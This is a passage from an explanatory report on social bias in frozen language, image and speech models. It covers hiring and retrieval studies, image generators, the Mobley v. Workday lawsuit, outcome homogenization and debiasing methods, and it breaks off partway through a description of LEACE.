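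Many retrieval systems already exclude names and photographs, according to Jouanneau and colleagues. Such a system passes any test that changes only the name, as the redacted applications did in Isley and colleagues' study, whatever else it infers from the text. These tests also don't measure whether the top-ranked applicants are qualified. Wilson and Caliskan knew only which occupation each résumé came from, while Jouanneau and colleagues had a language model rate how well each freelancer suited each brief.

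### How closely the tests resemble hiring software

Deployed systems usually do more than compare two frozen vectors. In the pipeline that Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) consider typical in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, a language model first puts résumés and job descriptions into a structured form, and a fine-tuned embedding model then ranks them by cosine similarity. The first step may discard some signs of a person's background. Wilson and Caliskan's team, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025), said that they did not fine-tune their models on specialised data.

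Most of the researchers who built that pipeline work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They tested it with 100 artificial candidates, five jobs and nine changes to details such as sex, age and disability. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits for every group. A few measures of rank stability and ranking quality were borderline, but one of these results came from the neutral baseline, so it can't indicate bias. The results are mildly reassuring about one small demonstration but give little evidence about other systems.

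Researchers can also study real rankings. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) analysed 412 lists of at least 100 candidates each from a résumé search engine, drawn from searches for 35 terms in 20 American cities. It estimates how much attention each group receives, assuming that attention falls steadily down the list. Such lists are more realistic than artificial tests, but researchers can't tell from them whether an applicant would have ranked differently under another name. Court cases over hiring software may eventually reveal more about how deployed systems work.

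The Malt study suggests that companies have a strong reason not to leave their embedding models frozen. On real past interactions between clients and freelancers, an unmodified Arctic model scored 0.42 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning it on the company's historical data raised the score to 0.57, and fine-tuning on the artificial profiles raised it to 0.54. Fine-tuning on historical data makes the ranking more useful, but it also lets past clients' preferences influence the ranking, along with any label bias that a purely frozen system would have kept out.

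## What happens when a frozen model feeds images, speech or control?

A frozen model can rank photographs the same way it ranks résumés. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images. Its training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so a search program can compare a typed query directly with stored photographs. There is a good deal of evidence about bias in this kind of model, less for image generators and speech models, and very little for agents.

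### Training data and CLIP's associations

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The models had between 102 million and 5 billion weights and were trained on a total of 26 datasets. The tests use the effect size d described earlier, with pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures as the attributes. Some tests use only text or only images, and others combine the two.

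| Closer to pleasantness if d is positive | Average d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments (over weapons) | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Flowers (over insects) | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Women (over men) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| European Americans (over African Americans) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Young people (over old) | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The associations with groups of people are weaker and less consistent than those with objects. For age, the models linked older people with pleasantness in images but younger people with pleasantness in text, and the average obscures this difference. Ghate and colleagues report that 79% of all results matched the direction found in humans, but eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. If all the results from those eight tests matched, the figure for groups of people is about 69%.

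The researchers then fitted a regression to find which model features went with a higher d. Size, design and the amount of training data had no significant effect, but the choice of dataset did. They used CC12M, whose developers had replaced people's names with a placeholder, as the reference dataset. Eight other dataset families were associated with a significantly higher d. Seven had coefficients between 0.31 and 0.40, and DFN, whose developers used neural networks to select high-quality pairs of images and captions, had a coefficient of 0.61. These coefficients compare datasets with one another and don't measure what share of the bias comes from the data.

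Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase bias, but judging by their figures, the effect may depend on the type of filter. Developers filtered a pool called CommonPool to make both DFN and another dataset, DataComp, and DataComp's coefficient (0.36) is slightly below CommonPool's (0.40). The CommonPool group includes some filtered versions, so this doesn't strictly compare filtered with unfiltered data. Quality filters for text corpora also had mixed effects.

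It is also unclear whether DFN increased social bias specifically, because the regression gives each dataset a single coefficient for all the tests, including those on flowers and weapons. A dataset that teaches a model more about what people find pleasant would raise the coefficient without increasing social bias. The study's accuracy results are consistent with this explanation. Models that did better on 35 image tasks had a higher d for flowers and instruments in every combination of text and images (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82). For race, only the comparison within images showed a clear correlation (0.35). For gender, the clear correlations were negative, so more accurate models linked men more closely with pleasantness.

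Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) give the best figure for how much of a model's bias its training data explains, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used image models to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found that men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related content. A linear formula based only on how often each gender appears with a given category in the captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. This is a correlation, and some or all of the remaining 30–40% may also come from the data, because simple counts miss much of what a dataset contains.

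### From association to search result

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, followed these associations into search results. They used two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another image-text model, without training them further. One experiment took 1,000 portraits from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men), many of them blends of real photographs. For each portrait, the researchers computed

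score = (average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words) / (standard deviation of all these cosines),

using 25 words of each kind. They then had each portrait retrieve the 500 closest sentences from a pool based on about 20,000 words, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged human ratings of how pleasant those words are.

Within each group, portraits with higher scores retrieved more pleasant words, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Three related experiments gave averages of 0.78 to 0.91. The average across all 114 analyses was 0.83, but 42 of these were baselines, such as checking whether a pleasant picture retrieves pleasant words.

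Ghate and colleagues say that their design "does not fully establish causality". A more basic limitation is that both measures come from the same cosine similarities. If a portrait lies closer to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones, a search with it will almost inevitably return more pleasant words from a larger list. The researchers reply that the link isn't automatic, because its strength varies between groups. In BLIP-2's text-to-image retrieval, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men.

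The correlation also doesn't measure the gap between groups, and would be just as high if portraits of every group had the same average score. But the averages did differ. On a standardised scale, they were −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for White women and men, and 1.21 for Asian women. Together with the correlations, these averages suggest that the models would return less pleasant words for portraits of Black people.

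In a frozen search system, nothing between the vectors and the ranking can correct an association, so the close link between the two measures is a real problem as well as a weakness of the study. When Ramos and colleagues put a trained network after CLIP, they found no significant link between CLIP's bias and the finished system's. The larger CLIP model showed stronger correlations than the smaller one, 0.88 compared with 0.78 for portraits of White women. But its baseline correlations were also higher, so the difference may only reflect less noisy measurements.

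### How an image generator uses a text encoder

An image generator also needs vectors for its prompts, and *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that developers often use a frozen encoder to produce them. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder is usually CLIP's. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly applies a second network, which estimates how much noise to remove:

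estimated noise = ε(f(P), z, t).

f(P) stands for the encoder's vectors for prompt P, z is the current noisy image in compressed form, and t is the step. After the last step, a decoder turns the result into a picture. Some generators combine encoders. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes FLUX.1-dev, which uses both CLIP and a language model called T5.

The image generator receives only the encoder's vectors, and it learns from captioned images which pictures go with which vectors. A skew towards male chief executives could come from the encoder, which may place "CEO" closer to "man" than to "woman", or from the training images, if those captioned "CEO" mostly show men. If the encoder had no gender associations but 90% of the pictures captioned "engineer" showed men, the generator would still learn to draw engineers mostly as men.

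### Encoder or captions?

*LightFair* (2025) argues that the text encoder contributes to gender bias in generated images. In Stable Diffusion, the vector for "CEO" was closer to the average male image, and the vector for "Nurse" was closer to the average female one. Across 80 occupations, a larger difference between an occupation's distances to the two averages correlated with a more uneven gender split in the generated images. Retraining the encoder to make the distances equal made the split more even.

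This shows that changing the encoder can reduce the skew, but not that the encoder caused it. Moving the vector for "CEO" towards "female CEO" would produce more women even if all the skew came from the training images. *LightFair* also concludes that the second network amplifies the encoder's bias, because for six occupations the difference was larger between image vectors than between text vectors. This is weak evidence, because image cosines and text cosines aren't necessarily on the same scale.

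Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied the captions instead. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures with their share in its training images:

amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|.

The average of 12.57 percentage points may overstate how much the model exaggerates its data, because the researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, while captions often do when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. In the researchers' example, women made up 25% of all the training images of engineers, but 10% of those whose captions gave no gender. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated, so it did not amplify the bias relative to the training images whose captions resembled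 the prompt.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing prompts with captions that were unlike them. Most of the skew was already in the matching training images, so on average the encoder could have added little. But Seshadri and colleagues didn't vary the encoder, and they left out occupations whose skew changed direction. They also couldn't determine from their data what the encoder had learned earlier, because OpenAI never released the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train it.

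Newer image generators often replace CLIP and T5 with a full language model. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators of each kind on 1,024 prompts. Those with a full language model followed the prompts more closely but produced less varied people. Naming one characteristic in a prompt could also reduce variety in the others. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. The two kinds of generator presumably also differ in their training images, so this comparison can't show that the language model is responsible.

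A more controlled test changed only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the language model. With the instructions, the vectors for neutral prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.712 with those for male wording and 0.682 with those for female wording. Without them, the figures were 0.705 and 0.692, so the gap shrank from 0.030 to 0.013. Removing the instructions also reduced bias in the pictures. This is good evidence that the text side can change who appears in an image, since the image network stayed the same. The test doesn't measure how much bias the language model's weights contribute, because it changed only the instructions.

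Park and colleagues also turned the vectors back into text and found that the demographic details in the text matched the pictures 64% of the time. That figure needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If three quarters of the texts described men and three quarters of the pictures showed men, unrelated texts and pictures would still agree on gender 62.5% of the time.

None of these studies measures how much of the skew comes from the encoder and how much from the captioned images. That would require training the same generator on the same images, once with each of two frozen encoders that differ in bias. The existing results suggest that much of the skew comes from the images, but that the text vectors can still shift it.

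### Speech models

Speech models provide parallel evidence. Many of them learn from recordings without transcripts, and developers then reuse their vectors. In *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested three families of models trained on 960 hours of English speech. They adapted the association test, using emotionally positive and negative recordings as the attributes and about 60 speakers per group. They also ran it on ordinary acoustic measurements, which involve no pretrained model. A positive d means the first group lies closer to the positive recordings.

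| Features | Women / men | Young / old | American / Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram (acoustic) | 0.03 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| MFCC (acoustic) | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| MelHuBERT base | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| HuBERT base | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Wav2Vec2 small | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Wav2Vec2 base | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The most useful comparison for MelHuBERT is with its input, the Mel spectrogram. The gender bias score rises from 0.03 in the spectrogram to 0.92 in the model's vectors. Longer pretraining generally led to higher scores, but larger models were not consistently more biased.

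The association here favours women, young people and Americans, but not all of it is a learned stereotype. MelHuBERT already had high scores with random weights, before any training. Some of the gender result may also come from pitch or other sound qualities that women's voices share with cheerful recordings. That would explain why MFCC, a standard summary of a sound's frequencies, scores 0.50 without any pretraining.

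Lin and colleagues measured bias only in the models' vectors. They tested how well compressed versions of the models recognised speech sounds, but not whether accuracy differed between groups. The results therefore support the claim that pretraining biases the vectors, but don't show whether that bias would affect a system that uses them, such as one that detects angry callers.

### A language model as a game player's memory

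Some systems give a frozen language model inputs that aren't language. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which uses a frozen language model as the memory of a game-playing agent. The agent can see only part of a maze at a time, so it has to remember, for instance, whether it has already picked up a key.

HELM first converts each view of the game into a mixture of word vectors:

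x = Eᵀ softmax(β E P o).

The view o is a list of pixel brightnesses. P is a fixed matrix of random numbers that turns this list into a vector of the same length as a token vector. E contains the language model's vectors for all its tokens, so E P o gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and x is the weighted average of the token vectors.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and, for one view, "door" scores 2, "king" 1 and "river" 0. With β = 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising β to 10 gives "door" almost all the weight. Because P is random, the choice of word is unrelated to what the view shows.

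The frozen model, Transformer-XL, processes these mixtures one after another as if they were text, and its output vector summarises the game so far. A separate small network converts the current view into a second vector. A head takes both vectors and chooses the next move. Training on the game's rewards changes only the head and the small network.

In a game that involves fetching a key, unlocking a door and picking up an object, HELM learned faster than an agent whose memory was trained from scratch. It also beat versions that fine-tuned the language model. Replacing the pretrained weights with random ones made the agent worse and less reliable, so pretraining on text helped. This may be because learning to predict text teaches a model to keep track of earlier events in a sequence. The meaning of the words probably didn't help, since the closest word to a view of a closed door was "recollection".

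### Social bias where there are no people

HELM's language model learned from Wikipedia articles and may well link some occupations with men. But the games contain mazes, keys, doors and invented enemies, not people. There are no groups to treat differently, so neither a demographic parity gap nor an equalized odds gap can be calculated. If the random matrix happened to put a key near the word "nurse", a stereotype about nurses would affect no one, and a different matrix would put the key near another word. The HELM paper reports no test of social bias.

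If the agent's camera showed people, visible differences between them would mostly survive the random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between views. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the formula in the paper implies that the squared distance between two given views would change by more than 30% in only about two of every 100 million cases. The head could learn to use the differences between people if the rewards favoured one group. As in the admissions experiment, the unfairness would come from the training signal.

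A later version, *Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023), makes a more direct route possible. It replaces the random projection with CLIP, which finds the words closest to each view and passes them to the language model. These words are often wrong. In one game, CLIP labelled a ball "miner" and a key "narrow". The agent still learned the task, because it only needed different words for the two objects. A trained head can therefore work around a wrong label if the label is consistent and the head can learn from the rewards what matters.

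The retrieval experiments suggest that when people are in view, CLIP might put more flattering words into the agent's memory for some groups than for others. *Semantic HELM* acknowledges that pretrained models reflect prejudices found on the web and that an agent built on them might too, but expects no social harm from the memory itself. That expectation is reasonable for the paper's environments, which involve mazes, animals and objects on a screen. However, the paper reports no experiment on social bias, and the expectation is untested for a robot that works among people. A simple check would be a correspondence test that changes only the apparent race or gender of a person in the scene.

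## Which harms remain when a system produces no text?

A system that produces no text can still do harm through scores, rankings, pictures and stored vectors, although it can't use a slur, tell a stereotyped story or put the wrong nationality into a summary. Much of the remaining harm is allocative, meaning that it affects who gets resources or opportunities, but a search engine or an image generator can also demean a group.

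OpenAI gave a warning of this kind when it introduced its embedding models in 2022. Neelakantan and colleagues wrote that biased embeddings may reinforce prejudices in the corpus and spread them to downstream tasks. Until better tests of bias existed, they wanted developers to restrict and monitor the use of such models, particularly where biased vectors might influence "the allocation of resources and opportunities to people". They based the warning on earlier research into other models and reported no actual harm. Such restrictions are hard to enforce, because a company that sells vectors usually can't see how its customers use them.

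### From a vector to a person

In *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech*, Duffy reports an example of unfair allocation from Hilke Schellmann, who wrote a book on AI in hiring. A résumé tool gave more points for the word "baseball" than for "softball". Schellmann guesses that several of the résumés the tool had analysed mentioned baseball, so it treated the word as a sign of a good candidate. Softball is mainly a women's sport in the United States. A woman who lists it gets a lower score for a job that has nothing to do with sport, and she gets no interview if the recruiter reads only the highest-scoring résumés. This is an anecdote, and the tool may not have contained a language model. The same thing could happen less visibly with frozen embeddings, because the head would weight hundreds of unnamed numbers instead of one odd word.

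Unequal visibility doesn't require anyone to decide against a person. If a client reads only the first ten profiles in a search and a freelancer's profile is fourteenth, the client never considers the freelancer. Experiments with changed names and gendered job titles have shown that some real embedding models reorder people this way. But the researchers ran those searches themselves, so nobody lost work as a result.

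Stereotyped images are the easiest of these harms to see. Suppose a publisher requests thirty pictures of engineers from an image generator for a schoolbook. The frozen encoder turns the word into vectors, and the image network produces mostly pictures of men. This skew is well documented. It is plausible that pupils who use the book would come to think of engineers as men, but the studies of image generators did not measure that effect.

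Stored vectors can also reveal private traits. A recruitment firm might delete old résumés but keep their embeddings for searching. Someone with access to the database could embed a few thousand public biographies with the same model, train a logistic regression to predict the subjects' gender, and apply it to the stored vectors. The admissions study shows that this is feasible, since a regression could still predict applicants' gender fairly well after the researchers had removed names and pronouns. Freezing makes it easier, because every customer of an unaltered model gets the same vector for the same text, so a regression trained on one company's data may work on another's. Stored vectors may also expose health information. One plaintiff in a lawsuit against the software company Workday alleges that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave, according to Maatman,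 Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The technical possibility is well established for gender, but that does not show that anyone has misused stored vectors in this way.

### Dialect and unequal accuracy

A system can also treat a group worse by making more mistakes about its members. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) traced one possible cause through the whole process by comparing texts in Standardized American English with African American English versions with the same meaning.

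Suppose a housing office uses a frozen model with a head to sort emails by urgency, and a tenant writes in African American English. The tokenizer first splits the email into tokens. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text that mostly uses standard spellings, so "building" may be one token while "buildin'" becomes three. Across seven tokenizers, Yang found that texts in African American English needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than the standard version, though Indian and Singaporean English typically needed fewer.

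When processing the tokens, all nine base models predicted African American English less well. Their loss averaged 0.56 higher per token, so the probability they gave the actual token was typically lower by a factor of about 1.75 (e^0.56). The tokenizer does not fully explain the difference between dialects. When Yang had nine post-trained models process the text character by character, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

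The head receives only the resulting vector. In all nine post-trained models, a logistic regression could tell from an internal vector which dialect a question was in, with an accuracy of at least 99%. Yet a separate embedding model gave pairs of tweets with the same meaning an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Vectors can therefore reflect the shared meaning and still reveal the dialect. A cosine of 0.92 also leaves room for different treatment. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine are

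√(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.40

apart, so in a similarity search the change of dialect could alter a score by up to 0.40. The actual change would usually be much smaller, but even a tiny one can reorder close neighbours in a ranking.

Yang also measured the models' answers to 1,200 questions on mathematics, logic, programming and planning. When GPT-5.5 reasoned first, it answered 91.1% correctly in Standardized American English and 88.0% in African American English, so the dialect raised its error rate by about a third. Without reasoning, the figures were 63.3% and 59.6%. Random typing errors and translation into other languages reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points, compared with about 3 for the dialect.

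The evidence about where the gap arises is weaker. Yang compared gradients, which are the changes that training on a text would make to a model's weights. The gradients for two dialect versions of the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for unrelated questions in Standardized American English. Yang concludes that models find the dialect harder to learn from. But deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text had almost the same effect (0.36), so the measure may mostly reflect unusual spelling. Ten reward models, which score answers during post-training, favoured one dialect on some tasks and the other on others. Yang trained no models, so the study can't show at which stage the gap begins.

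The evidence for the tenant's case is also incomplete. Lower accuracy has been documented in the answers models write, and a dialect signal in their vectors, but Yang did not train heads for practical tasks and compare their errors between dialects. A head trained on enough labelled emails in African American English might do equally well on both dialects, but one trained almost entirely on standard English would have few, if any, such examples to learn from.

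### The same people rejected everywhere

If an employer wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant can usually try another. That protection weakens when employers rely on the same model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the result outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. They measure it as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

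If the systems' errors are independent, H is about 1. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. With independent errors, the chance that all five employers wrongly reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. In the middle row of the table, a shared model wrongly rejects the same 10% of applicants everywhere, and each employer independently rejects a ninth of the rest. Each employer's total is still 20%.

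| Source of errors | Wrongly rejected by each employer | Wrongly rejected by all five | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Half from a shared model | 2,000 | 1,000 | 313 |
| All from a shared model | 2,000 | 2,000 | 625 |

An auditor who examined the employers one at a time would find the same error rate for each. Comparing men and women might also show no difference, because the people the model repeatedly fails may not all belong to one group.

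Human prejudice is usually less uniform than the bias of a model that many firms share. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly had a reasonable chance of fair treatment at another.

Their own experiments partly support the worry about shared components. They trained classifiers for several tasks on data about the same people, such as predicting employment and health insurance from census records. Classifiers that shared training examples generally failed the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate examples from the same source. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. With both RoBERTa and CLIP, training a head on frozen features made the errors more homogeneous than fine-tuning did, but image classifiers trained from scratch had more homogeneous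 errors than either. The image tasks, detecting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, were also far removed from hiring. The language tests used unrelated datasets, so they could compare only groups, not individuals. Freezing one popular model could plausibly lead to more repeated rejections of the same applicants, but these experiments don't measure that.

Repeated rejection can be fair. Bommasani and colleagues note that when candidates outnumber jobs, some people will get none, and that law firms can all reasonably reject someone who hasn't passed the bar exam. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites the opposing argument that systematically excluding people at scale is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. The disagreement matters most for the errors in the table, where applicants are qualified and a different screening tool would have let many of them through.

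*Algorithmic Pluralism* also reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service. However, companies that share a supplier do not necessarily use the same model. Workday told a court that its three disputed hiring features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them.

### Decisions that become labels

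A biased decision can also affect people who apply later, if the system learns from it. Suppose equal numbers of equally good men and women apply to a company each year. Recruiters lean slightly towards men, so women receive 9 invitations for every 11 that men receive. The company trains a head on these invitations, and the next year's recommendations have the same ratio. If recruiters then lean towards men by the same amount when choosing from the recommended applicants, and this repeats each year, the ratio of women to men after n years is (9/11)ⁿ.

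| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of invitations | 45% | 40% | 35% | 31% | 27% |

A head that just copied old decisions would keep the share at 45%. The share falls because recruiters apply their bias again to a list that already reflects that bias. Only the head changes, so the language model can stay frozen throughout.

Wrongful refusals are hard to correct because their outcomes are missing. A lender eventually sees the default on a loan it should have refused, but it never learns that an applicant it turned away would have repaid, so the next training set contains no evidence of the mistake.

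The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* allege a loop of this kind. According to the court order, they say that one tool detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends such candidates less often. Workday disputes that it trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The arithmetic shows how feedback could make bias worse, but not that this has happened in a real product.

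### Why the harm is hard to notice

A score contains no offensive words for a content filter to catch or for a user to save and complain about. The Workday order describes a tool, Candidate Skills Match, that gives employers a label for each applicant, such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If the name of a college moved an applicant from "good" to "fair", the applicant would look to the recruiter like any other "fair" candidate.

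Applicants see even less. Derek Mobley, who brought the case, applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., according to Duffy. The timing suggests that no person read the application. It doesn't show whether the rejection came from a learned model or a simple rule, such as a required licence, or how the software treated other applicants.

Detecting the bias requires either results for many people whose groups are known or a chance to run altered applications through the tool. The plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get such evidence even with a court's help. In May 2026 a judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant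 data, because Workday had no right to demand the data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The court did order Workday to produce documents it had prepared for federal employment regulators.

Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but it means that the people best able to find a bias have a reason to keep the finding private.

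### What *Mobley v. Workday* has established

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after companies that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact to proceed. These claims concern neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group.

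So far the court has mostly decided who may sue and on what grounds. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make the company liable as their agent. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar for this step as low. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law and the disability claim based on signs of illness to continue. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs had added without permission. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, as Law360's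 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their claims as a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

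Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone therefore doesn't prove that the software was biased. But the similar outcomes aren't good evidence that it was fair, because most applications end in rejection or silence, and people who had been hired would have had little reason to join the case. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

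The court in the Workday case has not found that any of the tools discriminated, that they scored a particular plaintiff, or that they contain a frozen language model. Workday denies the claims and told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions. The case is good evidence that this kind of harm is hard to prove, but so far we can learn almost nothing from it about how common the harm is.

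### Legal duties

American law mostly deals with hiring tools after someone complains, but some states and cities have added their own rules. A Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools and can impose fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

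The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, whether or not they produce text. Their providers will have to examine training data for possible bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Existing laws against discrimination still apply.

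The duty to examine data is harder to meet when the model is frozen. A company that trains a head on past hiring decisions can check those decisions for bias, but it usually has no access to the pretraining corpus of a model it bought.

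## What can be done without retraining the model?

A developer who must keep a language model frozen can still change its input text, its output vectors, the head that uses them or the final decision. In Arzaghi and colleagues' tests, debiasing the model beforehand moved most decision gaps by less than 0.03. Some of the later changes have considerably larger effects, but most of them require data on which group people belong to, and several make the system less accurate.

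### Scrubbing the text

Scrubbing is the redaction described earlier, which removes or neutralises gendered words. It needs no group labels and works with any model.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested it on 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each has a short biography, structured data such as education and languages, and two suitability scores, one fair and one biased by gender. They embedded the biographies with nine frozen models, from the old GloVe vectors to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They then trained small neural networks on the biased scores, since a real employer would rarely have fair ones, and kept the fair scores to check the results.

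Scrubbing lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 97–99.5% to 74.5–80.2%, with fastText lowest and text-embedding-3-large highest.

Scrubbing improved the selections more than one might expect from these figures. The published rates imply that the 100 test applicants with the highest fair scores were 49 men and 51 women. With GloVe embeddings of the unscrubbed text, the system's top 100 included 48 of those men but only 18 of the women. With scrubbed text, it included 40 of the men and 31 of the women. Across the nine models, scrubbing reduced the gap between the shares of these men and women selected from 0.49–0.63 to 0.09–0.21.

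Scrubbing fails when the remaining wording still reveals gender. Only two of the nine scrubbed systems, both using OpenAI embeddings, gave the less-selected gender at least four-fifths as many places in the top 100 as the other. The researchers mention an earlier proposal to translate each text into another language and back, which might remove some gendered phrasing. They also warn that real CVs contain more varied clues than synthetic ones.

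### Removing a direction from the vectors

Erasure edits the vectors after the frozen model has computed them. Blanking out only the numbers that best predict gender has little effect, because the information about gender is spread across the whole vector. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CLIP vectors of 512 numbers, computed from photographs of faces. Replacing the 100 numbers most useful for predicting gender with neutral values reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for gender only from 94.7% to 94.0%.

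Most methods therefore remove a direction, which is a weighted sum of all the numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced this approach for word embeddings in 2016. They estimated a gender direction g, of length 1, from pairs such as "he" and "she", and changed each word that should be neutral to

w′ = w − (w · g) g.

The table applies this to four invented word vectors, with g = (1, 0). The last column shows a later method, LEACE.

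| Word | Original | After removing g | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.7) |
| receptionist | (−0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| surgeon | (0.7, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.7) |
| mechanic | (0.5, −0.3) | (0, −0.3) | (−0.1, −0.1) |

Removing g makes every word equally close to "he" and "she". But the second number still averages 0.5 for the two jobs stereotyped as female and 0.1 for the two stereotyped as male, so some of the stereotype remains.

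Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that gender associations remain in real word embeddings after Bolukbasi's correction. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations and sorted them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original associations 99.9% of the time before the correction and 92.5% after it. A nonlinear classifier trained on some of these words predicted the associations of others with 98.3% accuracy before the correction and 88.9% after it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg argue that a résumé classifier could learn from such similarities to favour men.

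Later methods learn what to remove from labelled examples. INLP, from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing. *LEACE* (2023) instead gives a formula for the smallest linear edit that makes the two groups' average vectors identical. For two groups, it amounts to

x′ = x − t(x) δ,

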